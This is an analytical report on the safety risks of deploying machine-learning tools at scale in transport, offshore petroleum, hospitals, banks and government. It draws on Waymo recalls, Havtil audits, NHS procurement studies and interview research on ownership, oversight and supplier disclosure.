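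The department restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, barring its driverless cars from California's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the ban. The department has authority only in California, but Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips in all five areas where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. If the cars share a fault, there is little reason to trust the same software on freeways in other states.

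On 19 November, the company filed two more recalls. One was for the closed lanes, where it reported no collisions or injuries. It was still working on a remedy. The other followed a collision at a junction, where a car had obeyed a police officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The vehicle counts in the table come from the official filings, except those for November 2026, which come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

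| Recall | Vehicles or systems | Repair | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Software, 5–17 November 2025 | Further incidents and a new federal query |
| Flooded roads, 2026 | 3,791 | Interim limits on driving, by 20 April 2026 | Work on a permanent remedy |
| Construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Software, 16–29 June 2026 | Further entries from October |
| Closed lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | None by 23 November | Too recent to judge (freeway service had already stopped) |
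| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | Software, complete by 6 November 2026 | Too recent to judge |

### What a fleet-wide update can and cannot repair

Central updates are a major safety advantage when the repair is right. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. By the end of that day, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps for every affected vehicle. In a conventional recall, the manufacturer has to persuade owners to visit a garage, and many never do. Human errors are also hard to correct across many drivers, because other drivers learn very little from one driver's narrow escape from a flood.

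Software updates make it faster to distribute a repair but not to diagnose a fault, and every site or vehicle keeps the fault while engineers look for the cause. Waymo's school-bus repair reached the whole fleet in 12 days, but the company had needed 44 days after the first known incident to find the cause, write the new software and begin sending it out. Cloudflare's engineers also spent most of the company's outage looking for the cause.

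Waymo's record also suggests that it is easier to withdraw a tool from dangerous conditions than to correct its behaviour in them. Limiting service in bad weather or pausing freeway driving works even if nobody yet knows why the cars go wrong. The software repairs to how the cars handle school buses and construction zones depended on the company fully understanding the fault, and further incidents followed both. These are only a few cases from one company, and the incidents might have been more frequent without the repairs.

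The harm from these faults appears to have been small so far, but a future fault could affect many more cars. The fleet in the table grew by almost half in a year, and Claims Journal cites reports that Waymo plans to expand it to 20,000 cars. If a future release made each car commit one dangerous violation every 100 days, the present fleet would commit about 45 a day, and a fleet of 20,000 would commit 200, until the cause was found.

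### Shared suppliers, cloud services and base models

Separate organisations can share a fault without knowing it. Two hospitals may buy tools from different suppliers, but both tools may run in the same cloud company's data centre. The suppliers may also have adapted the same base model, a large general-purpose model that developers adjust for particular tasks. A weakness in the base model could then appear in both tools, even though the hospitals share no contracts, staff or software of their own.

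This concentration is central to Pendleton and colleagues' case for sturdier infrastructure. They warned in January 2024 that daily life depends on a handful of very large cloud companies, and they think several major outages since then support that warning. AI adds to this dependence because most of the investment is again going to a few companies. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and acquired security problems they still struggle with.

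The beta-factor formula shows how much a hidden connection between two systems can increase the time that both are down. Suppose a water company has a main forecasting tool and a backup from another supplier, each unavailable 1 percent of the time. If they fail independently, the company will be without both for about 53 minutes a year. If a fifth of each tool's downtime comes from a cloud service that they share, the figure rises to 18 hours. The company could not detect this difference from either supplier's own reliability record.

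Pendleton and colleagues add that AI depends on the same electricity, water and telecommunications systems that it helps to manage. A grid operator might therefore lose a forecasting tool during a blackout, when it needs the tool to respond. Backup generators at data centres make this less likely, but they do not protect every telephone line and network link between the data centre and the operator. Cloudflare had a smaller version of this problem during the outage, when most customers could not log in to its control panel because the login page relied on another Cloudflare service that had also failed.

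The report is more convincing about incentives and timing than about the level of risk. It explains why the consequences of faults differ between sectors. A faulty model at a bank may cause a needless fraud alert, while a faulty control system at a utility might cut off power or water. The report also argues that resilience measures are affordable now, while companies are investing heavily, and will become harder to add later. That seems right for contracts and network designs, which can last for decades. But cloud outages can't be used to estimate how often errors in a base model would spread to the products built on it.

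Concentration also has a safety benefit that any remedy should preserve. A large supplier can employ specialists and monitor its systems day and night, which a small hospital cannot. Suppose ten hospitals each lose their own systems for three days a year, at different times, and then all move to a cloud service that fails for half a day a year. Each hospital's downtime falls by more than 80 percent, so each has a good reason to switch. But during that half day, the region has no unaffected hospital to send patients to. No single buyer has to bear the consequences for the region or even consider them, which is the best argument for having a regulator or a group of buyers examine shared dependence across a whole sector. In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky recommends stress tests of AI infrastructure for a similar reason. Kolasky, one of the Carnegie co-authors, also works for Exiger, which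 sells supply-chain risk services.

### Would different models help?

Using different models at different sites can limit the effect of a shared fault, but having only a few models may help little. In the 100-site example, a single shared model left 365 site-days of work uncovered each year. If the company used two models at 50 sites each, and they failed independently, the total would fall only to 329, because when one model failed, the 50 working sites could cover just five of the 50 that were down. With ten models at ten sites each, the total would drop to about 52, but the company would have to buy, test and monitor ten products.

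If each working site had the spare capacity to take on a whole extra site's work, two models would be enough to cover almost everything. Organisations therefore need to plan model diversity and spare capacity together.

Using a second model can also lead to more deaths if it is less accurate. Suppose a screening network sees 1,250 cancers a year, and its best model misses 5 percent of them while its second choice misses 7 percent. Using the second model for half of the patients would add about 12 missed cancers a year. If the network used only the best model, a faulty update that lowered its sensitivity by five percentage points for three months would cause about 16 extra misses. Splitting patients between the models would prevent only about 8 of those, because half of the patients would still depend on the faulty model. It would therefore reduce the total number of misses only if such faults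 happened more than about three times every two years. The case for using two models would be much stronger if the fault could stop screening altogether or if the models were equally accurate.

A buyer also cannot assume that different models will fail independently. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of the same program and ran a million tests on each. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because people tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. Similar training data can be another source of shared failures in learned models. As described earlier, two companies' breast-screening products both recalled too many women after a change to the same newer X-ray machine.

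Diversity also fails to protect against a fault in a part that the different versions share. Cloudflare was running two versions of its routing software, but both read the same file. Waymo's closed-lane incidents in autumn 2026 involved both its fifth- and sixth-generation systems, according to Wilkins.

For many organisations, a backup that works differently will probably protect better than a second model, often at lower cost. A pump monitored by a vibration model can also have a simple temperature switch, which needs no network connection, training data or updates. The switch will miss faults that the model would catch early, but it will keep working after an update disables the model at every site. Organisations can limit the damage further by releasing updates gradually and quickly restoring the previous version if one fails, provided they do this for data files and settings as well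 as the model.

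## What Norway's offshore regulator and operators report

Norwegian regulations require offshore oil and gas companies to keep their safety barriers sufficiently independent and to qualify new technology (show that it meets safety requirements) before relying on it. The industry's experience with AI therefore gives some indication of how well existing safety rules work as AI tools spread. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil) regulates these companies. It also oversees offshore wind, seabed minerals and carbon dioxide storage (Bergh, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Safety*), but its findings on AI concern petroleum. Havtil (2025) counted 62 fixed and 40 mobile petroleum facilities at the start of 2025, and 25,000 offshore employees.

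Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), all of Havtil, list the tools they see in use or under development, including image recognition for corrosion, drones, automated cranes, and software for planning wells and maintenance. Engineers or operators use most of these tools for advice. Some, such as automated drilling systems, are starting to control equipment under human supervision, and a few underwater inspection robots work without supervision.

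Some of these tools are already widely used. Equinor, Norway's largest oil company, uses AI to monitor more than 700 rotating machines through 24,000 sensors, according to Offshore's *AI helping Equinor speed up seismic interpretation, well planning* (2026). World Oil's *Aker BP expands deployment of AI-powered drilling surveillance technology* (2026) reports that Equinor's competitor Aker BP is extending the use of a camera system across its drilling fleet to look for signs of an unstable well.

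### Risk as consequences with uncertainty

Since 2015, Norway's petroleum regulations have defined risk as the consequences of an activity, with associated uncertainty. Havtil clarified the definition because it sometimes saw companies focus narrowly on probabilities and consequences, an approach that assumes fairly stable and familiar processes.

Suppose that two ways of inspecting pipes each miss an estimated 1 percent of dangerous corrosion. The estimate for human inspectors comes from 20 years of records on many platforms, while the estimate for a model comes from a test on photographs from one platform, in which it missed five of 500 corroded patches. The model's true miss rate on that platform could easily be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.3 percent, and it could be much higher on a platform with different paint or lighting. A calculation based only on the two estimates would leave out this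 uncertainty and treat the methods as equally risky. Under the Norwegian definition, the company has to take into account that it knows less about the model's miss rate than about the inspectors'.

If a company knows too little about how a solution will affect safety, the regulations also require it to choose solutions that reduce the uncertainty. The regulations do not define how much uncertainty is too much, so much depends on the judgement of the people doing the assessment.

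Lootz and colleagues think this approach suits AI particularly well. Havtil has tracked gas leaks, well-control incidents and other possible precursors of major accidents since 1999, and the paper credits much of the industry's improvement to investigating them. There is no comparable history for AI. They also say that asking developers about uncertainty has been a good way to start a useful conversation, although their only evidence is their own experience.

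### What Havtil's staff found

The paper draws on audits, meetings with suppliers and operators, conferences and commissioned studies since 2018. It does not report how many companies or projects these covered, or how often each weakness appeared, and it often discusses AI together with other digital technology. Havtil also chooses its audits based on risk, so the projects it examined may not be typical. The findings are good evidence that certain weaknesses exist in a strictly regulated industry, but they cannot show how common they are.

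Many of the developers were new to the industry. Lootz and colleagues met developers and managers who did not know that they had to qualify new technology before deployment. They found no requirement for development teams to be competent in risk assessment and no plans to familiarise them with offshore work. Contact between developers and the companies' own safety specialists appeared limited. Developers need to understand the hazard to judge whether a test result is good enough. Lootz and colleagues mention models with 70, 80 or 90 percent accuracy in testing. A developer from online retail might be pleased with 90 percent, but a gas-leak model that missed one leak in ten would need strong additional safety barriers.

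Companies sometimes said that users had taken part in the project. Havtil's staff met user representatives, but some had joined late, and others had mainly considered normal operations rather than how the tool would perform in an accident. Projects often left out safety delegates, who represent workers on health and safety, even when the tool would significantly change how people worked. They seldom involved specialists in human performance.

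Another common answer was that a person would always be there to step in. Lootz and colleagues found that many managers and developers seemed unaware of research showing that people monitor reliable automation poorly, and that projects did not adequately assess workload or excessive trust. In an interview about the paper, Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry*, Lootz describes this reliance on human monitoring as a general finding.

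Companies also tended to assess each system separately, as if one person would be using one tool, but a real control room has several people and many tools. Each risk assessment could be correct and still leave out the combined load on an operator. For example, if six tools each raised one alarm every ten minutes at busy times, each would meet the American alarm standard described earlier, but together they would give a single operator six alarms in ten minutes, three times the most that a person can manage.

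Suppliers of bought-in products did not always tell customers about changes or updates, and it was sometimes unclear who would maintain the products. The researchers in Grampian were able to connect a sudden rise in errors with an update to their X-ray machines, but a company that had not been told about an update could not do the same.

Some of the development teams that Lootz and colleagues met did much better. They understood major accidents and offshore work well and were keen to qualify their tools before deployment. The paper does not explain what these teams had in common, which would have been useful to other companies. Developers disagreed about chatbots that use company documents to answer questions. Some valued them highly, while others strongly opposed using them in high-risk work because an invented answer or a small change of wording could distort safety information.

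*Kunstig Intelligens (KI)* (Lootz, 2026), a set of slides from February 2026 for a Havtil seminar on maintenance, again lists these weaknesses: missing risk assessments, AI systems that companies have not qualified, and somewhat unclear plans for maintaining models.

### Why there were no reports of AI incidents

By 2025, nobody had reported an AI-related incident to Havtil. Lootz and colleagues had seen no systematic reporting within companies, and they knew of no investigation of such an incident in the industry worldwide. There were no criteria for deciding what counts as an AI-related incident.

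There is little sign that this changed in 2026. Lootz's slides call for more sharing and learning across the industry but mention no new criteria. Energidepartementet's *Sikkerhet og arbeidsmiljø i havindustriene på norsk sokkel* (2026), a report to the energy ministry by a group of unions, employers and authorities, stresses openness about reporting incidents in general. Its summary mentions AI only as one of the forces changing the industry.

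The lack of reports is weak evidence that AI has caused no incidents. Havtil receives a report only if somebody notices that something went wrong, traces it to an AI tool and decides to report it as AI-related. Suppose that AI contributes to 20 incidents a year. If staff notice half of them, trace a fifth of those to the tool and report a tenth of the traced incidents as AI-related, Havtil would receive one report every five years on average. In any single year, it would have an 82 percent chance of receiving none.

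A company can also report an incident involving machine learning to the regulator as another kind of incident. If a model fails to detect corrosion and the pipe later leaks, the company will report a gas leak. The investigators may find the corrosion without asking why nobody inspected that pipe sooner.

Most of Havtil's risk indicators for the industry improved between 2018 and 2025, and a majority of the working group considers safety stable and high. AI has evidently not caused a large rise in serious incidents. But these figures cannot show whether AI has prevented some accidents and contributed to others, because they do not separate facilities that use it from those that do not.

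### The case for moving quickly

Lootz and colleagues quote the head of a major operator as saying that the biggest risk with AI is not using it. Havtil's *Set to separate winners from losers* reports that Karl Johnny Hersvik, chief executive of Aker BP, holds this view and calls AI a "make or break" issue for the company. In a keynote, Hersvik set a target of increasing efficiency by more than 300 percent.

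This is mainly a commercial argument, but there is also a safety argument for speed. If a tool finds corrosion that inspectors miss, delaying its use leaves dangerous pipes in service longer. A drone inspection can spare a worker a climb. The operator's chief executive quoted in the paper also favoured using AI to monitor safety barriers, since it could handle thousands of checks at once. Equinor says its machine monitoring has improved safety and made sudden shutdowns less likely, but Offshore gives no accident or failure rates to support this.

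An interviewee in Havtil's *On human terms* welcomes AI for monitoring safety equipment and keeping people away from hazardous work, but wants machine learning kept out of control systems until companies can document that it is reliable and that people can keep control. This distinction seems sensible because a company can often gain the safety benefits of better inspection without letting the model operate any machinery. However, systems can easily move from giving advice to exercising control. Torleif Husebø of Havtil says in the regulator's *AI requires a holistic perspective* that systems for optimising drilling are only a small step from having a safety-critical effect.

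### Three roles in a gas leak

*Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, by three Equinor specialists (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025), offers a more detailed way to assess these differences. It criticises existing approaches for either testing a model's predictions in laboratory-like conditions or demanding so much detail that companies would struggle to comply. It proposes adding AI to the bow-tie analysis that companies already carry out for each installation. In that analysis, an AI tool can act as a technical barrier, support a technical barrier or support a human task. The table applies these roles to an invented gas leak from a compressor.

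| Role of the AI | What it does | What an error could do |
|---|---|---|
| Technical barrier | Recognises the leak from sensor readings and shuts down the compressor | Gas keeps escaping, or a false alarm stops production |
| Support for a technical barrier | Checks in the weeks before the leak that gas detectors and shutdown valves still work | A dead detector stays in place and gives no warning |
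| Support for a human task | Sorts through a flood of alarms and suggests where the leak is | The operator isolates the wrong section or sends people towards the gas |

Checking the detectors might seem the safest of these uses, because the model controls nothing and has no part in the emergency. But it can change how often people test the equipment. Suppose that each detector has a probability λ of failing in a year, that staff test it every T years, and that the model catches a share c of failures at once. A failure that the model misses lasts for half the test interval on average, so the chance that the detector is dead when gas escapes is roughly:

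λ × (1 − c) × T/2

With a 2 percent yearly failure rate, annual tests and no model, the chance that the equipment won't work when needed is 1 percent. If the company installs the model and, to save work, tests only every four years, that chance depends on how many failures the model catches. It falls to 0.4 percent if the model catches 90 percent of them, but rises to 2 percent if it catches 50 percent. The change improves safety only if the model catches more than 75 percent. That share is hard to establish because, as Ringstad and colleagues note, companies have plenty of data from normal operation but little from failures. If drift later makes the model worse, staff might not find out until the next test, up to four years away.

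The framework partly answers the criticism that bow ties overlook how a tool changes the people around it. Ringstad and colleagues list over-reliance, loss of skill, unclear responsibilities and a lack of resources for maintaining the model among the ways AI can weaken a barrier. They also ask how to assess the combined performance of people and AI, and what to compare it with.

Ringstad and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the approach still needs practical tools and methods, and they do not test it on a real installation. The approach also deals with only one installation at a time, so separate bow ties for 20 platforms might each show adequate protection without showing that all 20 depend on the same model.

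### Independent detection and the existing rules

The central argument of the study by Markussen and colleagues for Havtil is that a shutdown valve or a human override helps only if something triggers it. Companies cannot rely on software to reveal a danger it has created, so they need a separate way to detect the danger. A pressure switch with a fixed limit can do this for a gas vessel, but an equivalent is much harder to find for a maintenance plan that wrongly leaves a valve in service for another year. Even a manual override is not independent if its software runs on the same computer as the model.

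*Understanding the safety impact of AI in offshore industries* is a study by DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies and advises on industrial safety. It combines published research with the views of in-house experts, so it gives a reasoned account of what could go wrong but does not measure how tools in use perform.

Markussen and colleagues expect AI to spread first in documents, computer code and advice, then in control functions such as lifting and drilling. They do not expect it soon in dedicated safety systems, where standards for software are very strict. Standards for control systems are looser, and there are few for advisory and planning systems. AI is therefore easiest to introduce where there is the least guidance, even though bad advice can also lead to an accident. The study recommends common guidelines for the industry, and DNV says a joint industry project is developing some.

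In May 2025, Havtil sent operators, rig owners and onshore plants a memorandum explaining that its existing rules already apply to AI. Havtil's *Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) sets out what this means in practice:

- Tests must cover failures and accidents as well as normal operation.
- Companies must document how they trained and tested a system, including the data they used, and make this available to the regulator.
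- The display must show users the limits and uncertainty of a result.
- Enough trained staff must be available to monitor the system at all times.
- A maintenance programme must look for declining performance and correct it.
- Fire and gas detection, emergency shutdown and process safety systems must still work independently of other systems if they contain AI.

Many of these points match weaknesses that Havtil's staff had seen, such as user representatives who considered only normal operations. The memorandum gives companies less excuse for not knowing the rules, but it does not specify how accurate a model must be or how companies should prove its accuracy. In Havtil's *Artificial intelligence is also a risk factor*, its director general, Myhrvold, accepts that the regulations may lack references to good industry standards for AI.

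### Automated drilling spreads before qualification

The audits of automated drilling show what can happen when a company expands a deployment despite knowing the rules. Novos, a system from the supplier NOV, links drilling automation tools and gives drillers a common screen for them. Havtil's published findings do not describe it as machine learning, although Lootz lists automated drilling among the industry's uses of AI. The case is therefore better evidence about how companies expand deployments than about the faults of learned models.

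*Report after audit of Equinor and KCA Deutag Askepott Oseberg South* (2022), which Havtil published under its former name, Petroleum Safety Authority Norway, describes how Equinor rolled out Novos. Equinor began requiring the system in some drilling contracts in 2018. Its evidence to support first use came from a 2019 factory test for the Johan Sverdrup field, but nobody had installed or used the system there before Equinor extended it to other facilities. Equinor had also planned to evaluate Novos on the first three mobile facilities before extending it further, but it never did, and at least eight facilities adopted the system.

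In March 2022, the auditors visited one of them, the Askepott rig, and found seven breaches of the regulations. Drillers described error messages and unexpected actions that were hard to understand. When in doubt, they switched to manual control, but the risk assessments did not cover the dangers of switching. Some said they had lost their "feel" for the well because they were watching more and doing less. Some add-on programs could not raise an alarm in the driller's cabin, so the driller depended on a phone call from shore. Training courses took place before the system was finished.

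The auditors reported no accident caused by Novos, and drillers who knew how to work manually could still take over. Most of these problems arose when crews used the system in their daily work, so a factory test of hardware and software could not have revealed them, and the evaluations that Equinor skipped were its best chance to find them early.

In June 2022, Havtil ordered Equinor to qualify the system by May 2023 and to take extra precautions in the meantime (Havtil's *Equinor/KCA Deutag*). In September 2025, Equinor confirmed that more facilities had started using Novos. It had kept the system's official status at "ready for first use", so the qualification had not advanced since the audit. Havtil's *Order to Equinor* (2025) calls this a serious breach of the regulations and requires Equinor to complete the qualification by 1 June 2026 and before any further facility starts using Novos.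 The order does not require Equinor to remove the system from rigs that already have it.

The deployment grew during the three and a half years between the two orders. In the same year as the second order, a paper by Equinor's own specialists argued for introducing AI in a controlled way and for qualifying tools throughout their life. Evidently, a company can have people who understand the problem well and still not apply their advice everywhere.

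Havtil has since acted earlier in at least one case. In December 2025, it audited automated drilling at another operator, Vår Energi, and again found breaches in how the company had qualified the technology, analysed its risks and handled known problems. Havtil's *Vår Energi risk assessment and qualification of automated drilling operations* (2026) requires the company to prove that the systems meet safety requirements before it starts using them. A failed test before use would delay a project, whereas Equinor would have to change how crews drill on several working rigs.

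## What interviews in hospitals, public bodies and industry show

As a regulator, Havtil can question companies and inspect their records. In other sectors, much of the evidence about how organisations handle machine learning comes from researchers' interviews with the people who buy, build and use it. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, followed a programme to install AI in English hospitals. Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2024), in *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*, asked Dutch professionals about risks in government. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed people who develop models for cars and telecommunications. Another team studied two Dutch banks,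 one using models to detect financial crime and the other to choose which customers to email about investing.

| Setting | People interviewed | Stage of the tools | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| English hospitals | Clinicians, IT and procurement staff, project managers and suppliers (51 interviews) | Buying and installing, March to September 2024 | Interviews, 57 observations and 166 documents |
| Dutch government | 12 data scientists, managers and staff of supervisory agencies, from ten organisations | In use | Interviews, analysed with concepts from system safety |
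| Dutch banks | 11 managers, developers and users, and 7 people from regulators and campaign groups | In use, late 2021 to early 2022 | Interviews, compared with eight kinds of vulnerability from earlier research |
| Cars, telecommunications and electronics | Engineers, a safety manager and two academics (ten interviews, five companies) | Mostly in development | Interviews, then group discussion of the themes |

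Findings about organisation are the most likely to apply beyond hospitals, government offices and banks to physical infrastructure, because a water company also has contracts, staff turnover and separate departments for data and operations. Findings about how people react to a tool's output apply less well. An analyst who receives a fraud alert has far longer to think than a control-room operator in an emergency, and a wrong alert cannot cause physical damage such as a burst pipe.

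Interviews about machine learning tools in wide use are scarce in energy, rail and water, partly because some of the tools are so new. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in grid control rooms as "still in its infancy". *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026) calls deployment the least documented part of its field. Existing interviews in such sectors often cover preparation for these tools. For *Insights from Railway Professionals* (2025), researchers recruited British railway staff through the union ASLEF and asked about the strangest objects they knew of on a track. *AI support in prehospital telemedicine* reports the views of 11 German doctors who support ambulance crews remotely on introducing AI.

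### The English chest-imaging programme

In 2023, NHS England launched a £21 million programme for 12 regional imaging networks to introduce AI at 66 of England's 124 acute hospital trusts. The tools check chest X-rays or CT scans for signs of disease, and some move urgent cases up the queue. Ramsay's team studied ten of the networks, three of them in depth.

| | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts agreed | November 2023 | March, May and September 2024 in the three networks studied in depth |
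| First use with patients | December 2023 | May 2024 at the earliest sites |
| Trusts using the tools | 66 | 24 by November 2024 and 43 by June 2025 |

Eighteen months after the planned start, 23 trusts still had no tool in clinical use. The delay was not in itself a safety failure, and part of it came from sensible precautions, such as running a tool silently before clinicians could see its output. But the original timetable left out much of the work of introducing tools at many sites.

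Trusts stored and reported scans on different computer systems, so staff often had to integrate the AI separately at each trust. One network had already standardised its systems and avoided this. Another decided to standardise while it was installing the AI, which delayed the AI further. A pilot at a single trust would have required only one integration, so it would not have revealed these problems.

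Approval was just as fragmented, because each trust had its own safety and data-protection procedures and many could not or would not process forms in another trust's format. Some committees met so rarely that projects stalled between meetings. But local review also found a real hazard that a single central approval might have missed. At one site, staff noticed that the imaging system did not control individual users' access, so untrained staff could see the AI's results. They decided to keep a log of who had been trained, but recognised that this would be much harder in an emergency department, where more people use the system and staff change more often. A shared assessment with a short local supplement would probably keep most of the benefit of local review with less work.

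During procurement, networks received between four and nine bids each, and some members of the selection panels doubted they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. Suppliers sent large amounts of technical material but rarely adapted it to the network's computer systems. Panel members thought a demonstration on those systems would have helped. Unsuccessful bidders then disputed some decisions, and these disputes, which included legal challenges, slowed the contracts.

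Sixteen suppliers bid, but the ten networks chose only two. The suppliers' products varied in purpose and in the type of scan they read, so they did not necessarily use the same model, but a faulty release from either supplier could affect several regions at once. Each network ran its own competition, and none was responsible for the resulting reliance on two suppliers.

Eight networks planned to train "super users", clinicians who would then teach their colleagues. The central rule was that a person reads the scan before looking at the AI's result, which should limit over-reliance. The rule does not prevent delays when the model gives an urgent scan a low priority, because the scan then waits longer before anyone looks at it.

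Seven networks also struggled to supply the figures that the programme required before deployment and every six months afterwards. Many trusts could not automatically link the separate systems that held the data. A trust with this problem would also find it hard to detect drift.

### Ownership after the pilot

A pilot project usually has an obvious owner, because one team has the budget, the knowledge and a reason to care about the result. Once a tool is widely deployed, the budget may end and the team may move on while the tool keeps running. Lootz and colleagues found that it was sometimes unclear who would maintain products bought for offshore use.

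Organisations can lose their knowledge of machine learning when people leave. A government data scientist told Delfos and colleagues that much of an organisation's knowledge of machine learning came from temporary consultants and was lost when their contracts ended. At the bank that used models to detect financial crime, permanent staff also changed so often that a privacy officer feared that eventually nobody would know how a model worked. The bank relied mainly on extensive documentation to guard against this.

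Suppose three people understand a model, each has a 20 percent chance of leaving in any year, and nobody trains replacements. The chance that all three have left after six months is about 0.1 percent, so a short pilot would almost never reveal the problem. After five years the chance is 30 percent. An organisation with 50 such models would then have about 15 that nobody on its staff understood.

Outside suppliers can fill this gap but can also make it permanent. Staff at the bank that used a model for marketing could change some settings but depended on an external firm to change the model itself. The bank had not formally defined who was responsible for the model or its output. *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (2026) reports similar dependence among financial companies, which have too few people with skills in both cybersecurity and machine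 learning.

Naming an owner for the model isn't enough if somebody else owns its data. At the crime-detection bank, data scientists owned the model, engineers were responsible for implementing it, analysts decided which customers to investigate, and the head of the department answered for the whole process. The IT department, however, owned the data sources. According to the data science manager, every new version of a model had to pass several governance checks, but changes to the data feeding it did not. The Cloudflare outage began with the same kind of gap, when a change to a database altered the file that its model used.

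Sharing responsibility more widely does not necessarily help either. A manager at a Dutch supervisory agency warned that people who know others are also responsible may assume that "it will probably be all right".

In the English hospitals, dedicated project managers arranged meetings, chased approvals and knew whom to ask. Where trusts had none, healthcare staff did this work on top of their normal jobs, or network staff tried to cover several trusts. Ramsay and colleagues finished their fieldwork before most of the tools went live, so they could not observe who took over later. Hospitals would be wise to decide who takes over before the project managers leave, because someone will still need to deal with software updates and falling performance.

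### Overruling an output and stopping the tool

Rejecting one wrong result takes much less authority than withdrawing a tool from every site. A radiologist in England can overrule an AI tool's reading of a scan. Suspending the tool across a network could involve several trusts, each with its own management, as well as the supplier and the staff who have planned their work around it.

Delfos and colleagues use four conditions from Leveson's work to judge whether a person can control a system. The person must know the system's goals and which dangers to avoid, be able to change what it does, understand how it behaves, and see what state it is in. If any one of these conditions is not met, the control can be useless.

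At the marketing bank, an analyst checked the model's list of customers before the bank sent any emails and could adjust the decision threshold, although the bank's instructions were not to change settings too often. But the list contained only customer numbers and did not explain why the model had chosen those customers, so the analyst could check little beyond a few points such as whether a customer had opted out of emails. A control-room operator who could override a recommendation but was given no explanation for it would be in a similar position, with much more at stake.

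The other bank had stronger safeguards. A separate team validated each crime-detection model before use, and data scientists checked its performance every month before passing the results to analysts, so they could hold back bad output. This works for a model that runs once a month, but there would be no time for such a review if a model were controlling a pump.

People with formal authority may also lack the knowledge or confidence to use it. One government manager said that ministers are responsible for departments that use data science, but that none had an affinity with the subject. Other interviewees thought staff needed to feel free to criticise a system, which is difficult when it appears to work. As one data scientist put it, "It has been working for years, so why should I criticize?"

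That remark comes close to the idea that systems tend to drift towards higher risk as cost pressure grows and people forget why a precaution exists. Delfos and colleagues otherwise found this idea missing from their interviews. Interviewees also said little about setting explicit safety limits, designing layers of control, or dealing with the wider causes of problems such as biased data. This is weak evidence that they had overlooked these things, because the researchers asked broadly about "the risks" and how to reduce them. But if the omissions reflect practice, they are serious. For example, without an agreed safety limit, nobody can say when a tool has become bad enough to stop using it.

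### Whether local staff see failures

Air traffic control shows how much experienced users can learn about a tool's faults. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed work in two British operations rooms and held discussions with 12 controllers, who use software that predicts when aircraft will come too close together. The researchers do not describe this software as machine learning, and the AI agents that motivated their study were still in development.

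One controller said that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool displayed "were never conflicts", and that the skill was in weeding out the false ones. Another thought a tool was right about 90 percent of the time but had learned when to be cautious. Controllers pass on this knowledge within their watch, the group that works the same shifts, and different watches use the same equipment in different ways.

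Procter and Rouncefield conclude that a tool need not be perfectly dependable as long as its users can recognise when to doubt it. This is persuasive for an established tool with stable faults, but wide deployment can undermine it. A new site receives the software without the colleagues who know its weaknesses, and an update can change those weaknesses at every site at once. Controllers would then have to learn the new weaknesses, and might meanwhile still trust the tool in situations where that is no longer safe.

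In their follow-up study, *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) add that controllers are trained never to rely solely on a tool when making a decision. British controllers must complete at least 14 hours of controlling a month to stay qualified. It is unclear whether they would keep the same skills if they spent those hours supervising an AI agent instead. The researchers suggest rotating roles and keeping some hands-on work.

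Bank staff also noticed faults, but sometimes only after release. Developers had not tested one crime-detection model in the case-management system that analysts use. Some of the model's first alerts contained no transactions, and some of the features it relied on were not visible in the customer's account. The analysts noticed this immediately, but were still waiting for a corrected version when they were interviewed.

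*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes an encouraging example from industry, predictive maintenance in a German car maker's chassis division with about 1,500 staff. Researchers interviewed a plant operator, a master craftsman, a systems specialist and a planner, and identified 77 challenges. Experts had first written the warning rules by hand, and machine learning was a proposed improvement. When unusual sensor readings appeared, operators and technical experts worked out the causes together and decided how to refine the system, which gave the people who understood the machinery a direct way to correct the software.

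### What developers and suppliers disclose

A local team can investigate a failure only if it knows enough about how the model was built. Heyn's interviewees often lacked that knowledge even though they worked in development. One described a requirement to collect images "under varying weather conditions" and asked what that meant. Another asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. If nobody has answered such questions, a fleet operator cannot tell whether the model was validated for the conditions in a town with long winters.

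Five interviewees said the safety standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance for developing models. The car industry's main standard, ISO 26262, addresses acceptable failure rates for hardware, but one engineer said it gives none for software and concentrates on the development process instead.

The companies often tried to manage this uncertainty with runtime monitors, programs that check a model while it is working. A monitor uses some of a car's limited computing power and can reject correct results as well as wrong ones. Suppose a model detects 95 percent of pedestrians and the monitor approves 98 percent of its correct detections. If the car responds only to approved detections, it will respond to about 93 percent of pedestrians. The monitor is worthwhile only if removing false detections prevents more harm than losing correct ones causes. An engineer also objected that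 companies were moving responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor, when it should rest on both.

Suppliers sometimes withhold the information needed to design a good monitor. An interviewee who worked on automated driving could not tell whether an error came from the car's classification of an object, its planning or its execution. The interviewee said the model was a black box because "we have a supplier and they don't want to tell us" the details. Heyn and colleagues recommend avoiding such restrictions. Their published quotations on this point come from a single interview, so they show that the problem exists but not how often buyers face it.

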